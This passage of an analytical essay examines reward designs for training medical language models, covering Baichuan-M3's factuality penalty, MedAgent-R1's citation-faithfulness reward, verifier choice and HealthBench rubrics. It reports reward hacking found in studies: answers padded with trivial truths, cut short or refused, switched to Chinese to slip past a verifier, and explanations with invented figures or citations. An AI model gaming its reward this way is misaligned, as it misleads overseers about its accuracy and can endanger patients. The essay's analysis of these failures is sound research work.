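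The weakness is that "give 80 mg of gentamicin" and "give 800 mg of gentamicin" are very similar texts, so a Supported verdict cached for the first may be reused for the second. *Baichuan-M3* acknowledges that claims with slightly different doses may pass as equivalent. Research suggests that embedding models tend to blur differences like this, so the problem is probably not rare. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested how well 13 embedding models capture numerical details in text and found an average accuracy of 0.54, where guessing would give 0.50. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026), similarity between numbers followed their spelling more closely than their size in 19 of 24 models. Neither result is about Baichuan's own embedding model.

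Baichuan tries to solve this problem by weighting claims, as described below. It is hard to see how that would help, since the weights also come from embeddings. A simpler safeguard would be to reuse a verdict only when the two claims have identical numbers and units.

### Padding the answer or cutting it short

The obvious way to use the verdicts is to subtract the hallucination rate from the task score:

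$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \alpha\,\frac{N_{\text{false}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. A model can lower this rate without correcting anything. Two false claims in ten make a rate of 20%. Add ten trivial truths, such as "gentamicin is an antibiotic" and "the kidneys filter the blood", and the rate falls to 10%. The nurse now has a longer answer with the same two errors in it. Baichuan calls this dilution. *Core* (2024) gives an extreme case, in which a biography that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times earns a perfect score for factual precision.

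In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found that padding emerged during training. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one of their early models said he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with several rewards and tested it on six sets of general questions. In the table, precision is the share of claims with support, and the last column shows how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

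| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Judge's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The reward for precision and detail produced the best factual scores but the worst answers, so anyone who saw only the first two columns would have chosen the wrong reward. Chen and colleagues found that the model had added true but general statements that had little to do with the question. Unsupported claims also fell by about half, so the model had done more than pad its answers.

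Their remedy was to ask a language model whether the new answer was better than the original model's. With $F$ supported claims out of $T$, and $J$ equal to 1 if the judge prefers the new answer and 0 otherwise, the reward in their main model is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + 0.1\,J$$

The added 1 makes very short answers less attractive, since a single true claim scores only 0.5. Padding can still raise the score. An answer with eight supported claims out of ten scores 0.73 before the judge's bonus, and adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises that to 0.86. The gain of 0.13 outweighs losing the judge's 0.1 bonus. Training went better than this calculation suggests, perhaps because the model could also score well by being right.

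The opposite trick is to say very little. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a long answer 1 point only if every claim in it had support, and subtracted small penalties for garbled text and thin content. On LongFact, a set of general questions that call for several paragraphs, the share of correct claims from their Qwen3-4B model rose from 89.9% to 97.3%, but the number of claims per answer fell from 22.6 to 14.7. That works out to 1.9 fewer wrong claims and 6.0 fewer correct ones in the average answer.

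Whether that is a good trade depends on which six the model left out. For a nurse who needs the dose, omitting the drug's history hardly matters, but omitting the blood test matters a great deal. A reward that only counts errors doesn't penalize either omission. On a harder set of biographies, the same model learned to refuse about 30% of the questions, and the main accuracy measure counted each refusal as fully correct because it contained no false claims.

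Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to keep the detail, but neither removed the trade-off with accuracy. One rewarded the model for making as many claims as it had before training, which produced longer answers and the lowest accuracy of the methods they compared. The other rewarded answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's, which barely changed the number of claims. They suspect that the judge kept choosing the shorter answers because the original ones contained so many errors. Only about 7% of the source texts behind their reference-based questions were about health and medicine, and one AI judge supplied all the training rewards. When they tried a different judge in early experiments, the results were worse.

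### Weighting the claims

Baichuan's remedy for padding works on the claims themselves. It groups claims whose embeddings are close together and keeps one from each group, so that ten versions of "gentamicin is an antibiotic" count once. Each remaining claim $c_k$ then gets a "saliency" weight, equal to its highest similarity to any sentence $s_j$ in the answer:

$$w_k = \max_j \cos\big(E(c_k),\,E(s_j)\big)$$

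Here $E$ is the embedding, and the cosine is a measure of similarity that reaches 1 for an exact match. The factuality score is the weighted share of bad claims, with a minus sign:

$$R_{\text{fact}} = -\frac{\sum_k w_k b_k}{\sum_k w_k + \epsilon}$$

where $b_k$ is 1 if the claim is Refuted or Uncertain and 0 if it is Supported, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

The grouping should stop the model from raising its score by repeating itself. An answer with ten claims weighted 0.9 each, two of them false, scores −0.2. If the model restates one of the true claims ten times in different words, the copies fall into a single group and the score stays at −0.2.

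Adding ten different trivial truths can still improve the score. According to *Baichuan-M3*, the weights concentrate the penalty on core errors and keep marginal text from diluting it. But a claim gets a low weight only if it is unlike every sentence in the answer, and even a trivial claim will usually closely resemble the sentence it came from. If the ten new claims also have weights of 0.9, the score improves from −0.2 to −0.1, as it did under the plain rate. A developer could instead compare each claim with the question, which would at least catch the lecture on immigration law.

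These weights seem even less likely to track clinical danger. Suppose the reply includes the sentence "Give the first dose by slow infusion, repeat it every 8 hours, and take a blood sample before the third dose." The claim about the interval is only a third of that sentence, so its similarity might be 0.6. "Gentamicin is an antibiotic" stands alone as a sentence and might get 0.95. With these invented but plausible weights, an error in the interval, which could deafen the patient, counts for less than a harmless error in a short sentence. Stating the interval in five places would not raise its weight, since only the best match counts.

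Grouping similar claims can also hide an error. If one paragraph correctly gives the interval as 48 hours and another gives it as 8, the two claims may fall into one group. The system keeps only one claim from each group, so it could discard the false one.

Even a better measure of what an answer is mainly about would not measure how much harm a wrong claim could do. A long reply on sore throats may end with half a line warning about a penicillin allergy. Weighting that warning properly requires a clinical judgement about what would happen if it were wrong, which semantic similarity does not provide.

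### Penalizing mainly the good answers

Baichuan's second remedy is for excessive caution. If every falsehood costs points from the start, the model may learn to write short, vague answers before it has learned to reason about a case. Baichuan therefore multiplies the factuality score by a gate $g$ that depends on the answer's task score $s$, which runs from 0 to 1:

$$R = s + g(s)\,R_{\text{fact}}, \qquad g(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(s-0.85)/0.2}}$$

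At a task score of 0.75, the exponent is 5 and the gate is 1/(1 + 148), or about 0.007. The gate rises to 0.5 at a score of 0.85 and to 0.993 at 0.95. The table shows the total reward for an answer with no bad claims and for one whose bad claims make up 20% of the total weight.

| Task score | Gate | Reward, no bad claims | Reward, 20% bad claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.007 | 0.750 | 0.749 |
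| 0.80 | 0.076 | 0.800 | 0.785 |
| 0.85 | 0.500 | 0.850 | 0.750 |
| 0.90 | 0.924 | 0.900 | 0.715 |
| 0.95 | 0.993 | 0.950 | 0.751 |

False claims barely lower the reward when an answer's task score is below 0.75. Even at 0.75, an answer would lose less than 0.01 if every claim in it were false. Suppose the model writes two answers to a difficult question. One has a task score of 0.74 and 30% bad claims, and the other scores 0.72 with none. The first gets the higher reward, 0.739 to 0.720, so training makes it more likely. The model is presumably also most likely to invent something when the question is difficult.

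There is a reasonable case for accepting this, because a weak answer already has a low task score, and if the model improves at the task, more of its answers will reach the range where the penalty applies. Habits it learns there may carry over to harder questions. Baichuan describes the gate as a kind of curriculum, in which the model learns competence first and strict accuracy later. The worry is that the penalty will never apply on questions where the model never becomes competent.

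The last column of the table shows that, with 20% bad claims, an answer with a task score of 0.80 earns more than one with 0.90. The gate rises so steeply around 0.85 that any answer with more than about 8% bad claims would earn more with a slightly lower task score. In principle, a model could learn to leave out something useful to stay below the gate. Average hallucination rates in Baichuan's training were at or below 8%, so this would affect only the worse answers, and the overall results show no sign that it happened on a large scale. Basing the gate on the average score for the question, instead of the individual answer's score, would remove most of this incentive.

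### The results

Baichuan tested the model with and without the factuality reward on HealthBench, a set of health conversations where a grading model scores the answers against criteria written by physicians. The refuted and uncertain rates are shares of all claims in the answers.

| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M3 without the factuality reward | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
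| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
| GPT-5.2 (high setting) | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

The factuality reward cut refuted claims by 48% and uncertain ones by 43%, while lowering the HealthBench score by 1.1 points. That loss is much smaller than the drop in answer length that Wang and colleagues saw, although the two studies used different models, questions and measures. In a separate comparison, a version that Baichuan trained with the plain penalty reduced hallucinations about as much, but its HealthBench score fell severely, as one would expect if the model had become too cautious. These comparisons test the weights and the gate together, so the gate might account for most of the benefit.

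At a rate of 2.45%, an answer with thirty claims contains about 0.7 refuted claims on average, down from 1.4. The nurse can therefore still expect a false statement in many long answers. The rates also count all claims equally, so she can't tell from them whether the errors that disappeared were the dangerous ones.

Baichuan ran these tests itself, with a stricter version of the verifier than it had used in training. GPT-5 extracted the claims, and the system ran new searches instead of relying on cached verdicts. These changes should catch many of the errors that the small extractor and the cache let through, but not errors that come from the search sources or from how the verifier reads them. Training may also have taught the model to write claims that this kind of verifier accepts. Chen and colleagues reduced that last risk by using different models for training and evaluation, but neither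 team had people check the results. In earlier work by Tian and colleagues, human checkers confirmed about two-thirds of the gain that the automatic score showed. That proportion may not apply here, but having physicians check a sample of answers would show, at fairly low cost, how much of the gain they confirm.

### Errors the model could have avoided

*Baichuan-M3* also tries to explain why the errors fell. Baichuan probed the model's stored knowledge about each claim and compared it with what the model wrote. Sometimes the stored knowledge is right but the answer is wrong. For example, a model may give the correct gentamicin interval when asked directly but write a different one in the middle of a long reply. In other cases the stored knowledge is wrong and the answer repeats it, which Baichuan calls an honest error.

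After the factuality training, the share of refuted claims that matched the model's stored knowledge rose to 44.9%, compared with 88.3% for supported claims. Baichuan concludes that the training mainly stopped the model from contradicting what it knows and added little new knowledge. The rise among refuted claims supports this. Baichuan's claim that the remaining errors are "predominantly" honest, meaning that they match what the model had stored, seems too strong because 44.9% is less than half. The other 55.1% still conflicted at least partly with the model's stored knowledge, so the same kind of training may bring further gains.

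*FLAME* (2024) compared two ways of teaching a model to write accurate biographies. Training on the model's own answers, ranked by their FActScore, made it more factual. Training it to imitate answers written with the help of retrieved documents made it hallucinate more, even though those answers were more accurate. The second method probably taught the model to state facts it didn't know. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards an answer for making true claims and for covering verified knowledge that the original model could already express, so it needs no searches during training. Rewarding coverage also makes it harder to score well by saying very little.

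Claim-by-claim training is more useful for common drugs than for rare ones. If the model has learned the right interval for gentamicin, the training can make it less likely to write the wrong one. If the model has learned an interval from an outdated guideline, the training may teach it to leave the interval out, but probably won't teach it what the current guideline recommends. To give the current recommendation, the model needs to read the guideline when it answers.

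## Rewarding explanations that the cited evidence supports

Retrieval means the model searches for documents before it answers. For the nurse's question about gentamicin, it would write a query such as "gentamicin dosing interval poor kidney function", and a search program would return the closest passages from a collection of guidelines, drug labels and research abstracts. The model reads these passages, searches again if needed, and writes an answer that cites them. If the collection contains the current guideline, the nurse can get the current interval and open the source to check it.

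A citation doesn't guarantee that evidence supports an explanation. The source may not exist, or it may contain nothing that supports the claim. A reward can penalize both failures, but a nonexistent source is much easier to detect.

### Citing papers that exist

Without retrieval, a model has to produce references from memory, and small models do this badly. Goyal's *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a student project for a Stanford course, uses a reward that checks only whether references exist. A program looks up each one in two databases of scholarly publications. If an answer has $N$ references, of which $V$ are real and $I$ are not, and $k$ of its $S$ sentences lack a citation, the reward is

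$$R = \frac{V - 2I}{N} - 0.1\,\frac{k}{S}$$

An answer with no references gets a reward of −1. Goyal trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO and tested it on 40 medical questions. The share of hallucinated references fell from 85.5% to 76.7%, so most were still invented. A 70-billion-parameter model from the same family did better without this training, at 68.5%. Goyal trained each model with only one random seed, so it is unclear how well the gain would repeat.

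The −1 is meant to stop the model from citing nothing, but it is too mild for a model this weak. If a share $h$ of the references is invented, the first term equals $1-3h$, which is below −1 whenever $h$ exceeds two-thirds. The trained model's average reward was −1.31, so it would have scored higher by leaving out references. It apparently never learned to do this, since its answers still had 7.7 references on average.

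The reward also doesn't measure relevance. When Goyal asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the untrained model cited a study on that subject. The trained model cited better-known papers on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia, which would not help a patient worried about their liver.

### A right answer with an invented reason

A reward that checks whether a source supports a claim needs a test for entailment. A passage entails a claim if anyone who accepts the passage should also accept the claim. "Gentamicin can permanently damage hearing" entails "gentamicin can harm the ears", contradicts "gentamicin never affects hearing", and is neutral toward claims about how often to give the drug. Natural language inference (NLI) models take a passage and a claim and estimate the probabilities of entailment, contradiction, and neutrality.

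*MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) gives an example of a right answer with an invented justification. A 62-year-old man has newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes and had a heart attack two years ago. The paper's model searched once and found a guideline that recommended metformin plus a drug with proven benefits for the heart. It correctly chose metformin and empagliflozin. To justify the choice, it added that drugs in empagliflozin's class had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in the EMPA-REG OUTCOME trial.

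The model had not looked up the trial. Empagliflozin reduced major cardiovascular events by 14%, and the 38% was the reduction in cardiovascular deaths. A grader who checked only the choice of drugs would give this answer full marks. A doctor who believed the explanation would think the drug prevented almost three times as many events as it did, and might monitor the patient less closely or dismiss other treatments.

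### Why answer-only rewards make this more common

Chen and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate about 38,000 worked examples from larger models. They kept only examples with a correct answer and an explanation that the retrieved passages supported well on average. They then applied GRPO with a reward for the final answer alone. Accuracy on four sets of medical questions, mostly from exams, rose from 69.6% to 74.6%. But the "fabrication rate", the share of claims in the explanation that either have no citation or cite passages that don't support them, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. By this definition, a true claim without a citation counts as fabricated.

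The likely reason is that the model has already memorized many of the answers. Every attempt with the correct answer gets the same credit, whether or not the model used the passages. Relying on them can be risky, because a search may return irrelevant or confusing passages. Attempts that rely on memory may therefore earn the reward more often, and training makes them more common. The instructions still require an explanation with numbered citations, so the model writes one after choosing the answer. Since the reward doesn't depend on the explanation, the model gradually loses the careful citing it learned from the worked examples.

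A test with swapped evidence supports this account. When Chen and colleagues replaced the retrieved passages with passages for unrelated questions, the answer-only model's accuracy fell from 74.6% to 69.4%, while the accuracy of a version trained to support its claims fell from 75.1% to 58.5%. The exact drops are uncertain because the figures before the swap seem to come from a larger set of questions. But the 11-point gap between the two models after the swap is hard to explain unless the answer-only model was relying mostly on memory.

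### MedAgent-R1's reward

The full MedAgent-R1 reward makes credit for a right answer depend on the explanation:

$$R = g\,r_{\text{acc}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{faith}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{valid}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{concise}}$$

The faithfulness score, $r_{\text{faith}}$, uses an NLI model as the verifier. Each claim in the explanation is scored by the highest entailment probability among the passages it cites, or 0 if it cites none. If every claim scores above 0.7, $r_{\text{faith}}$ is the average of these scores; otherwise it is −0.5. This prevents an explanation with one invented claim and nine good ones from getting a high score, as it could if only the average mattered. An explanation with no claims also gets −0.5, so leaving the explanation out doesn't avoid the penalty.

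The accuracy credit, $r_{\text{acc}}$, is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The gate, $g$, is 1 if $r_{\text{faith}}$ is positive and 0 otherwise. A right answer therefore earns no accuracy credit unless every claim passes the test, which removes the advantage of answering from memory and adding citations afterwards.

The other two terms score the searches. $r_{\text{valid}}$ is the share of searches that return text similar enough to the query, which discourages careless searching. $r_{\text{concise}}$ is a penalty that grows with each search and reaches −1 at eight searches. Without it, the model could collect many passages and cite them all for every claim, raising the chance that one would pass.

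The table scores two answers to the diabetes question, both recommending the right drugs. The entailment probabilities are invented.

| | Faithful answer | Unfaithful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Searches, all relevant | 3 | 1 |
| Entailment of its three claims | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.95, 0, 0 |
| Faithfulness score | 0.90 | −0.50 |
| Accuracy credit after the gate | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Faithfulness × 0.5 | +0.45 | −0.25 |
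| Search relevance × 0.2 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Search charge × 0.1 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Total reward | 1.61 | −0.06 |

A reward based only on the final recommendation would give both answers a score of 1. If the first answer had recommended the wrong drugs but kept its well-supported explanation, it would score 0.61, more than the right answer with two unsupported claims. That ordering is defensible if a clinician reads the explanation and notices that it doesn't justify the choice, but dangerous if the clinician reads only the recommendation.

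The reward also slightly favors saying less. An answer with one search and one claim at 0.95 would earn 1.66, more than the fuller explanation. Each additional claim adds another chance of failing the test and losing the accuracy credit.

### The results of MedAgent-R1

To see whether the explanations left out important evidence, Chen and colleagues had physicians list the claims that a good explanation should contain for each of 800 questions. The completeness score, from 0 to 100, measures the overlap with those lists. The last column is a safety score on HealthBench conversations.

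| Model | Accuracy | Fabrication rate | Completeness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 | 50.5 |
| Answer-only RL | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 | 51.3 |
| MedAgent-R1 | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 | 64.5 |
| GPT-4o with the same search tools | 84.3% | 8.8% | 79.2 | 61.5 |

The new reward cut fabrication to 4.7% with no loss of accuracy. Completeness also rose, so the model evidently didn't reduce fabrication by saying very little. Fabrication was 12.8% without the gate and 28.5% with both the gate and the faithfulness score removed, so those two parts accounted for most of the reduction. Removing the penalty for searches raised fabrication only to 5.8%.

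During answer-only training, the average of five quality grades rose from 3.42 to 3.65 on a scale from 0 to 5, while the grade for factual support fell from 3.25 to 2.82. A developer who tracked only the average could have missed this decline because the grades for correctness, relevance and consistency improved.

MedAgent-R1's safety score was 13.2 points higher than that of the model trained with answer-only RL. Chen and colleagues used 1,000 of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations and had GPT-5.5 grade the answers with their own rubric, so this is not an official HealthBench result. The comparison between their models is fair because all took the same test, but it shows only that GPT-5.5 judged MedAgent-R1's advice to be safer.

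GPT-5.5 also judged the fabrication rate, and its verdicts here are better supported. Two physicians checked 300 cited claims and agreed with it on 91.3% of them. The sample deliberately included extra claims that GPT-5.5 had marked as fabricated, so the agreement is stronger evidence for the large difference between the models than for the exact rates. A second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, put fabrication at 32.5% for the answer-only model and 5.2% for MedAgent-R1.

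The NLI verifier used in training is less reliable. On 200 test pairs, it detected about 84% of unsupported claims, and it can miss an explanation that misleads by omitting a caveat. The model has only 7 billion parameters. A 14-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern, with fabrication at 30.5% after answer-only RL and 4.3% with the full reward, but much larger models could behave differently. The accuracy tests are mostly exam questions, which are tidier than patients' own accounts.

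### Evidence from patient records and web-style questions

Answer-only training doesn't always weaken a model's use of evidence. In *EvidenceRL*, Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models to diagnose heart conditions from intensive-care records. Their correctness reward compares the model's diagnoses with the diagnosis codes in the record. Their grounding reward, which has twice the weight, uses a verifier to estimate the probability that the record entails the model's reasoning, minus the probability that the record contradicts it. The verifier checks the reasoning against one section of the record at a time, because relevant details can get lost in a long text.

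With Llama 3.2 3B, the average grounding score was 45 before training, 56 with the correctness reward and 77 with both rewards. Diagnostic performance, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 37.0 to 57.5 with the correctness reward alone and to 54.5 with both. The correctness reward also improved grounding in the two other models tested this way, whereas grounding fell in MedAgent-R1.

A plausible explanation is that a model can answer exam questions from memory but has to read a new patient's test results to diagnose them correctly, so rewarding correct diagnoses also encourages it to use the evidence. Chen and colleagues similarly expect fabrication to be worst where the model can answer from memory. If that is right, answer-only rewards may be less harmful for interpreting a patient's record than for answering general questions about drugs.

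EvidenceRL's headline results are probably too favorable because Tamo and colleagues used the same verifier to reward the models and to measure their improvement. Measured this way, the share of Llama 3.2 3B's diagnoses that were both correct and supported by the evidence rose from 31.8% to 61.6%. When they used an independent verifier, the gains across five models were between 1 and 16 percentage points. They attribute the smaller gains to the independent verifier's lack of biomedical training, but the models may also have learned to score well on the particular verifier used in training.

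A reward for using evidence can also interfere with learning to find the answer. In *Beyond Correctness*, however, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) improved both by training a search model with VERITAS, which can reward the model for reasoning properly from its search results. Compared with answer-only training, the average score for proper use rose from 0.61 to 0.70, and exactly correct answers rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. The test used general-knowledge questions, with Wikipedia as the source.

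When Xu and colleagues applied the faithfulness reward from the start, the score for using evidence reached 0.77, but only 43.3% of answers were correct. They regard this as reward hacking and suggest that the early reward kept the model from trying different ways to solve the questions. They instead trained on correctness alone for one pass through the data and then phased in the faithfulness reward. Baichuan's gate, which mostly spares weak answers from the factuality penalty, follows a similar idea.

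### Choosing a verifier

Any of these rewards can fail if the verifier is unsuitable, even if that verifier does well on standard tests. In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) trained a medical search model based on Qwen2.5-7B with four verifiers. They multiplied a score for matching the reference answer by $1+\phi$, where $\phi$ is the average verdict on the claims in the model's answer. An entailed claim counts +1, a neutral one 0 and a contradicted one −1.5, each multiplied by the verifier's confidence.

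BERTScore, the main quality measure, compares an answer with a physician's reference answer by matching the embeddings of the words in the two answers. The untrained model scored 0.538.

| Verifier used in training | Claims with support | BERTScore after training |
|---|---|---|
| Medical language model | 0% | 0.599 |
| Small clinical text classifier | 54.0% | 0.600 |
| GPT-4o-mini extracts claims, medical model judges them | 75.8% | 0.565 |
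| GPT-4o-mini extracts and judges claims | 86.1% | 0.591 |

The medical language model chose a verdict by comparing the probabilities it gave to the three labels. It labeled more than 97% of claims neutral, so $\phi$ was almost always zero and the multiplier almost always 1. The verifier therefore rewarded supported and unsupported answers equally, and only the match with the reference answer guided training. Ji and colleagues attribute this mainly to how the model chose labels. But the system also cut off the retrieved text after 256 tokens, and raising the limit to 768 was enough to increase the share of supported claims from 0% to 35.7%.

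GPT-4o-mini gave a much stronger signal, but the model learned to exploit it by writing shorter answers, which made fewer claims that could be contradicted. The average answer shrank from 394 to 130 characters. When asked whether eating psoriasis flakes could cause prion disease, a rare and fatal brain disorder, the model replied, "It may not lead to prion disease, but avoid eating psoriasis flakes." The verifier found one claim in this answer and accepted it, although the answer would tell a worried patient almost nothing.

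When Ji and colleagues added a penalty for short answers, the model stopped searching on 98% of questions. When they added a bonus for searching, the answers became short again. They then limited searches and turns according to the difficulty of the question, and 64.4% of the answers came out in Chinese, apparently because a verifier with English instructions was less likely to find contradictions in them. They stopped this by instructing the model to answer in English. After all four changes, the model's BERTScore was 0.601, about the same as with the small classifier.

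Accuracy on a held-out test would not have predicted these problems. The small classifier labeled 84.1% of test pairs correctly, and a distilled version of the medical language model had achieved 81.2% in earlier work. Despite that small difference, one found support for about half of the claims in training and the other for none. Test pairs are fixed and have a mix of labels, whereas in training the verifier checks claims the model has just written against whatever the search returned. GRPO also needs the verifier to distinguish between answers to the same question, which overall accuracy doesn't measure. Once it does, the model can start producing unusual answers that get good verdicts, such as one vague sentence or a paragraph in Chinese, which a held-out test is unlikely to include.

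A developer could catch much of this early by running the verifier on a few hundred of the model's own answers before training, then tracking answer length, searches and language during training. In the runs with GPT-4o-mini, the verifier's reward leveled off around step 50, and answers became much shorter about ten steps later. The language changed around step 140.

The evidence that a moderate verifier produces better answers is much weaker. The best BERTScore, 0.600, is only 0.001 above the score with the verifier that gave no signal and 0.009 above that with GPT-4o-mini. Ji and colleagues ran each setup once and acknowledge that the second gap could be noise. When they halved the weight of the small classifier's verdicts, BERTScore fell to 0.531, slightly below the untrained model, so the choice of weight seems to matter more than the choice between those verifiers. When they trained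 a different model, Qwen3-4B, the same classifier found support for 85.3% of claims, but the model didn't collapse into shortcuts in the same way. The strength of the signal therefore depends on the model as well as the verifier, and a strong signal doesn't always cause reward hacking.

BERTScore is also a poor measure of medical quality. Like Baichuan's cache, it relies on embeddings, so an answer that gave the gentamicin interval as 8 hours instead of 48 could still score well. It penalizes a correct answer that uses different wording or includes a useful warning missing from the reference. Ji and colleagues did not have clinicians evaluate the answers, so it is unclear which of the four models a doctor would have preferred.

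### When the source is wrong

Even a perfect entailment verifier would give a high faithfulness score to an answer that accurately copied an outdated interval for gentamicin. Training can penalize this error if the answer key is up to date. When the nurse asks her question, MedAgent-R1 has no answer key and doesn't run its verifier.

Training a model to rely on evidence may make bad evidence more harmful. When Chen and colleagues removed the retrieved text, MedAgent-R1's accuracy was 54.6%, compared with 67.8% for the answer-only model, which was better at falling back on memory. They tested missing and irrelevant passages, not false ones, so their results don't show how often MedAgent-R1 would repeat a mistake from a guideline. But a model that has learned to make only claims its sources support will probably be worse at overriding a source that is wrong.

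A correct source can also support a wrong conclusion. In EvidenceRL, the published categories imply that about 24% of the trained Llama 3.2 3B's diagnoses were wrong but had reasoning that the verifier rated as strongly supported by the patient's record. For example, breathlessness and swollen legs are good evidence for heart failure, but they also occur in kidney disease. Tamo and colleagues warn that well-cited reasoning may look authoritative when its conclusion is wrong, and recommend that clinicians use citations to review an answer rather than as a reason to trust it unreviewed. The nurse could open the cited guideline and check its date, but she would still need to know that a newer one existed.

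## Grading open-ended answers with rubrics

An answer can be bad advice even if every claim in it is true and well supported. Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C and asks how much paracetamol to give. The model replies that most fevers come from viral infections, that paracetamol can bring them down, and that the dose depends on the baby's weight. These claims are all true, and a guideline would support them, but a baby under three months old with that temperature needs urgent medical assessment. The model neither mentions this nor asks the baby's age.

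A fact check examines only the claims an answer contains, so it misses the omission. A reward can penalize the omission if someone has decided beforehand what a good answer to this parent should include. A rubric lists these decisions as weighted criteria, and a grader scores the answer against them.

### HealthBench

The best-known medical rubrics are in HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025 and Baichuan used to test its models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 conversations, which cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. The doctors wrote 48,562 criteria, or almost ten per conversation. Each conversation has its own rubric, so the rubric for the feverish baby could award points for asking the baby's age.

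Factual accuracy is one of five qualities that the criteria cover, along with completeness, communication, following instructions and understanding the context. The conversations fall into seven themes, including emergency referrals, seeking missing context and responding under uncertainty. An answer gains points for desirable content and loses them for undesirable content, and more important criteria carry more points. GPT-4.1 checks whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score depends on the total, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

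OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts on whether answers met a criterion with those of physicians, and found that the model agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other. But if physicians often disagree, a grader can match their level of agreement and still make many mistakes.

HealthBench scores have risen quickly. OpenAI's o3 scored 60% when the benchmark launched, nearly double the 32% scored by the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and Baichuan-M3 later reached 65.1%. On HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, no model exceeded 32% at launch. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) reports a score of 46.2% for GPT-5.

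OpenAI released a harder successor, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. It covers tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot, such as consultations, documentation and medical research. Three or more physicians wrote and revised each rubric, according to *HealthBench Professional*. About a third of the examples come from doctors who were deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* lists the launch scores:

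| Answers from | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

OpenAI built HealthBench and ran its own models on it. The models that scored above the physicians don't necessarily give better medical advice, because the scores partly measure how thoroughly somebody writes. A doctor might settle a question in two correct sentences but miss eight criteria that a longer reply would have met. When OpenAI released HealthBench, it noted that doctors don't usually write chat-style replies to medical questions.

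Other developers have made rubrics for local practice. *ClinConsensus* (2026) has 2,500 Chinese cases from 36 specialties. An answer passes if it covers enough of a case's requirements to reach a threshold calibrated against physicians' judgement.

### Turning a rubric into a reward

In *Baichuan-M3*, each criterion $i$ has a whole-number weight $w_i$ from −10 to 10. A grading model sets $a_i$ to 1 if the answer fits the criterion's description and to 0 if it doesn't. The task reward is

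$$R_{\text{task}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i a_i \;-\; \sum_{i:\,w_i<0} w_i}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

The first sum is the total points the answer earned. Subtracting the negative weights adds back the largest possible penalty, so the worst possible answer gets 0 and the best gets 1, however long the rubric is.

Suppose an answer about the feverish baby earns 10 points for saying that a baby under three months needs urgent assessment and 5 for asking the baby's age. It loses 10 for recommending aspirin, which can cause Reye's syndrome in children, a rare illness that damages the brain and liver. The absolute weights add up to 25, and the formula adds back 10 points.

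| Answer | Points | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions urgent assessment and asks the age | 15 | 1.0 |
| Only asks the age | 5 | 0.6 |
| Mentions urgent assessment, asks the age, recommends aspirin | 5 | 0.6 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0 | 0.4 |
| Only recommends aspirin | −10 | 0.0 |

The short, safe answer ties with the one that recommends aspirin, even though −10 is the heaviest penalty on the scale. If the rubric also gave 3 points for explaining how to take a baby's temperature, and only the aspirin answer explained this, the aspirin answer would score higher, 0.64 to 0.54. Good content can always make up for dangerous content when a reward adds the two together. A developer could prevent this with a gate like the one in MedAgent-R1, which would remove all credit from an answer that meets a criterion for serious danger.

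Penalties are also hard for AI graders to apply correctly. When Baichuan asked its grader whether an answer met a negative criterion, the grader often judged whether the answer was good in that respect, instead of whether the bad behavior was present. With the criterion "recommends aspirin", it could easily answer yes for a reply that sensibly avoided aspirin. The best answer in the table would then drop to 0.6, and the thorough one that recommends aspirin would rise to 1.0. Baichuan fixed this by writing separate instructions for positive and negative criteria.

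To write the criteria for its M2 model, Baichuan had language models draft them, clinical experts select and weight them, and language models expand the result into a larger collection. It then trained a smaller model to write rubrics during M2's training. On 100 cases, GPT-4.1 judged that this model's rubrics matched the experts' choices 92.7% of the time, but two criteria counted as a match if they assessed the same aspect of an answer. "Advises a visit to the doctor this week" might well match "advises going to hospital now" by that standard, so the figure doesn't establish that the rubrics called for the right action.

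### Does a rubric train better than a single rating?

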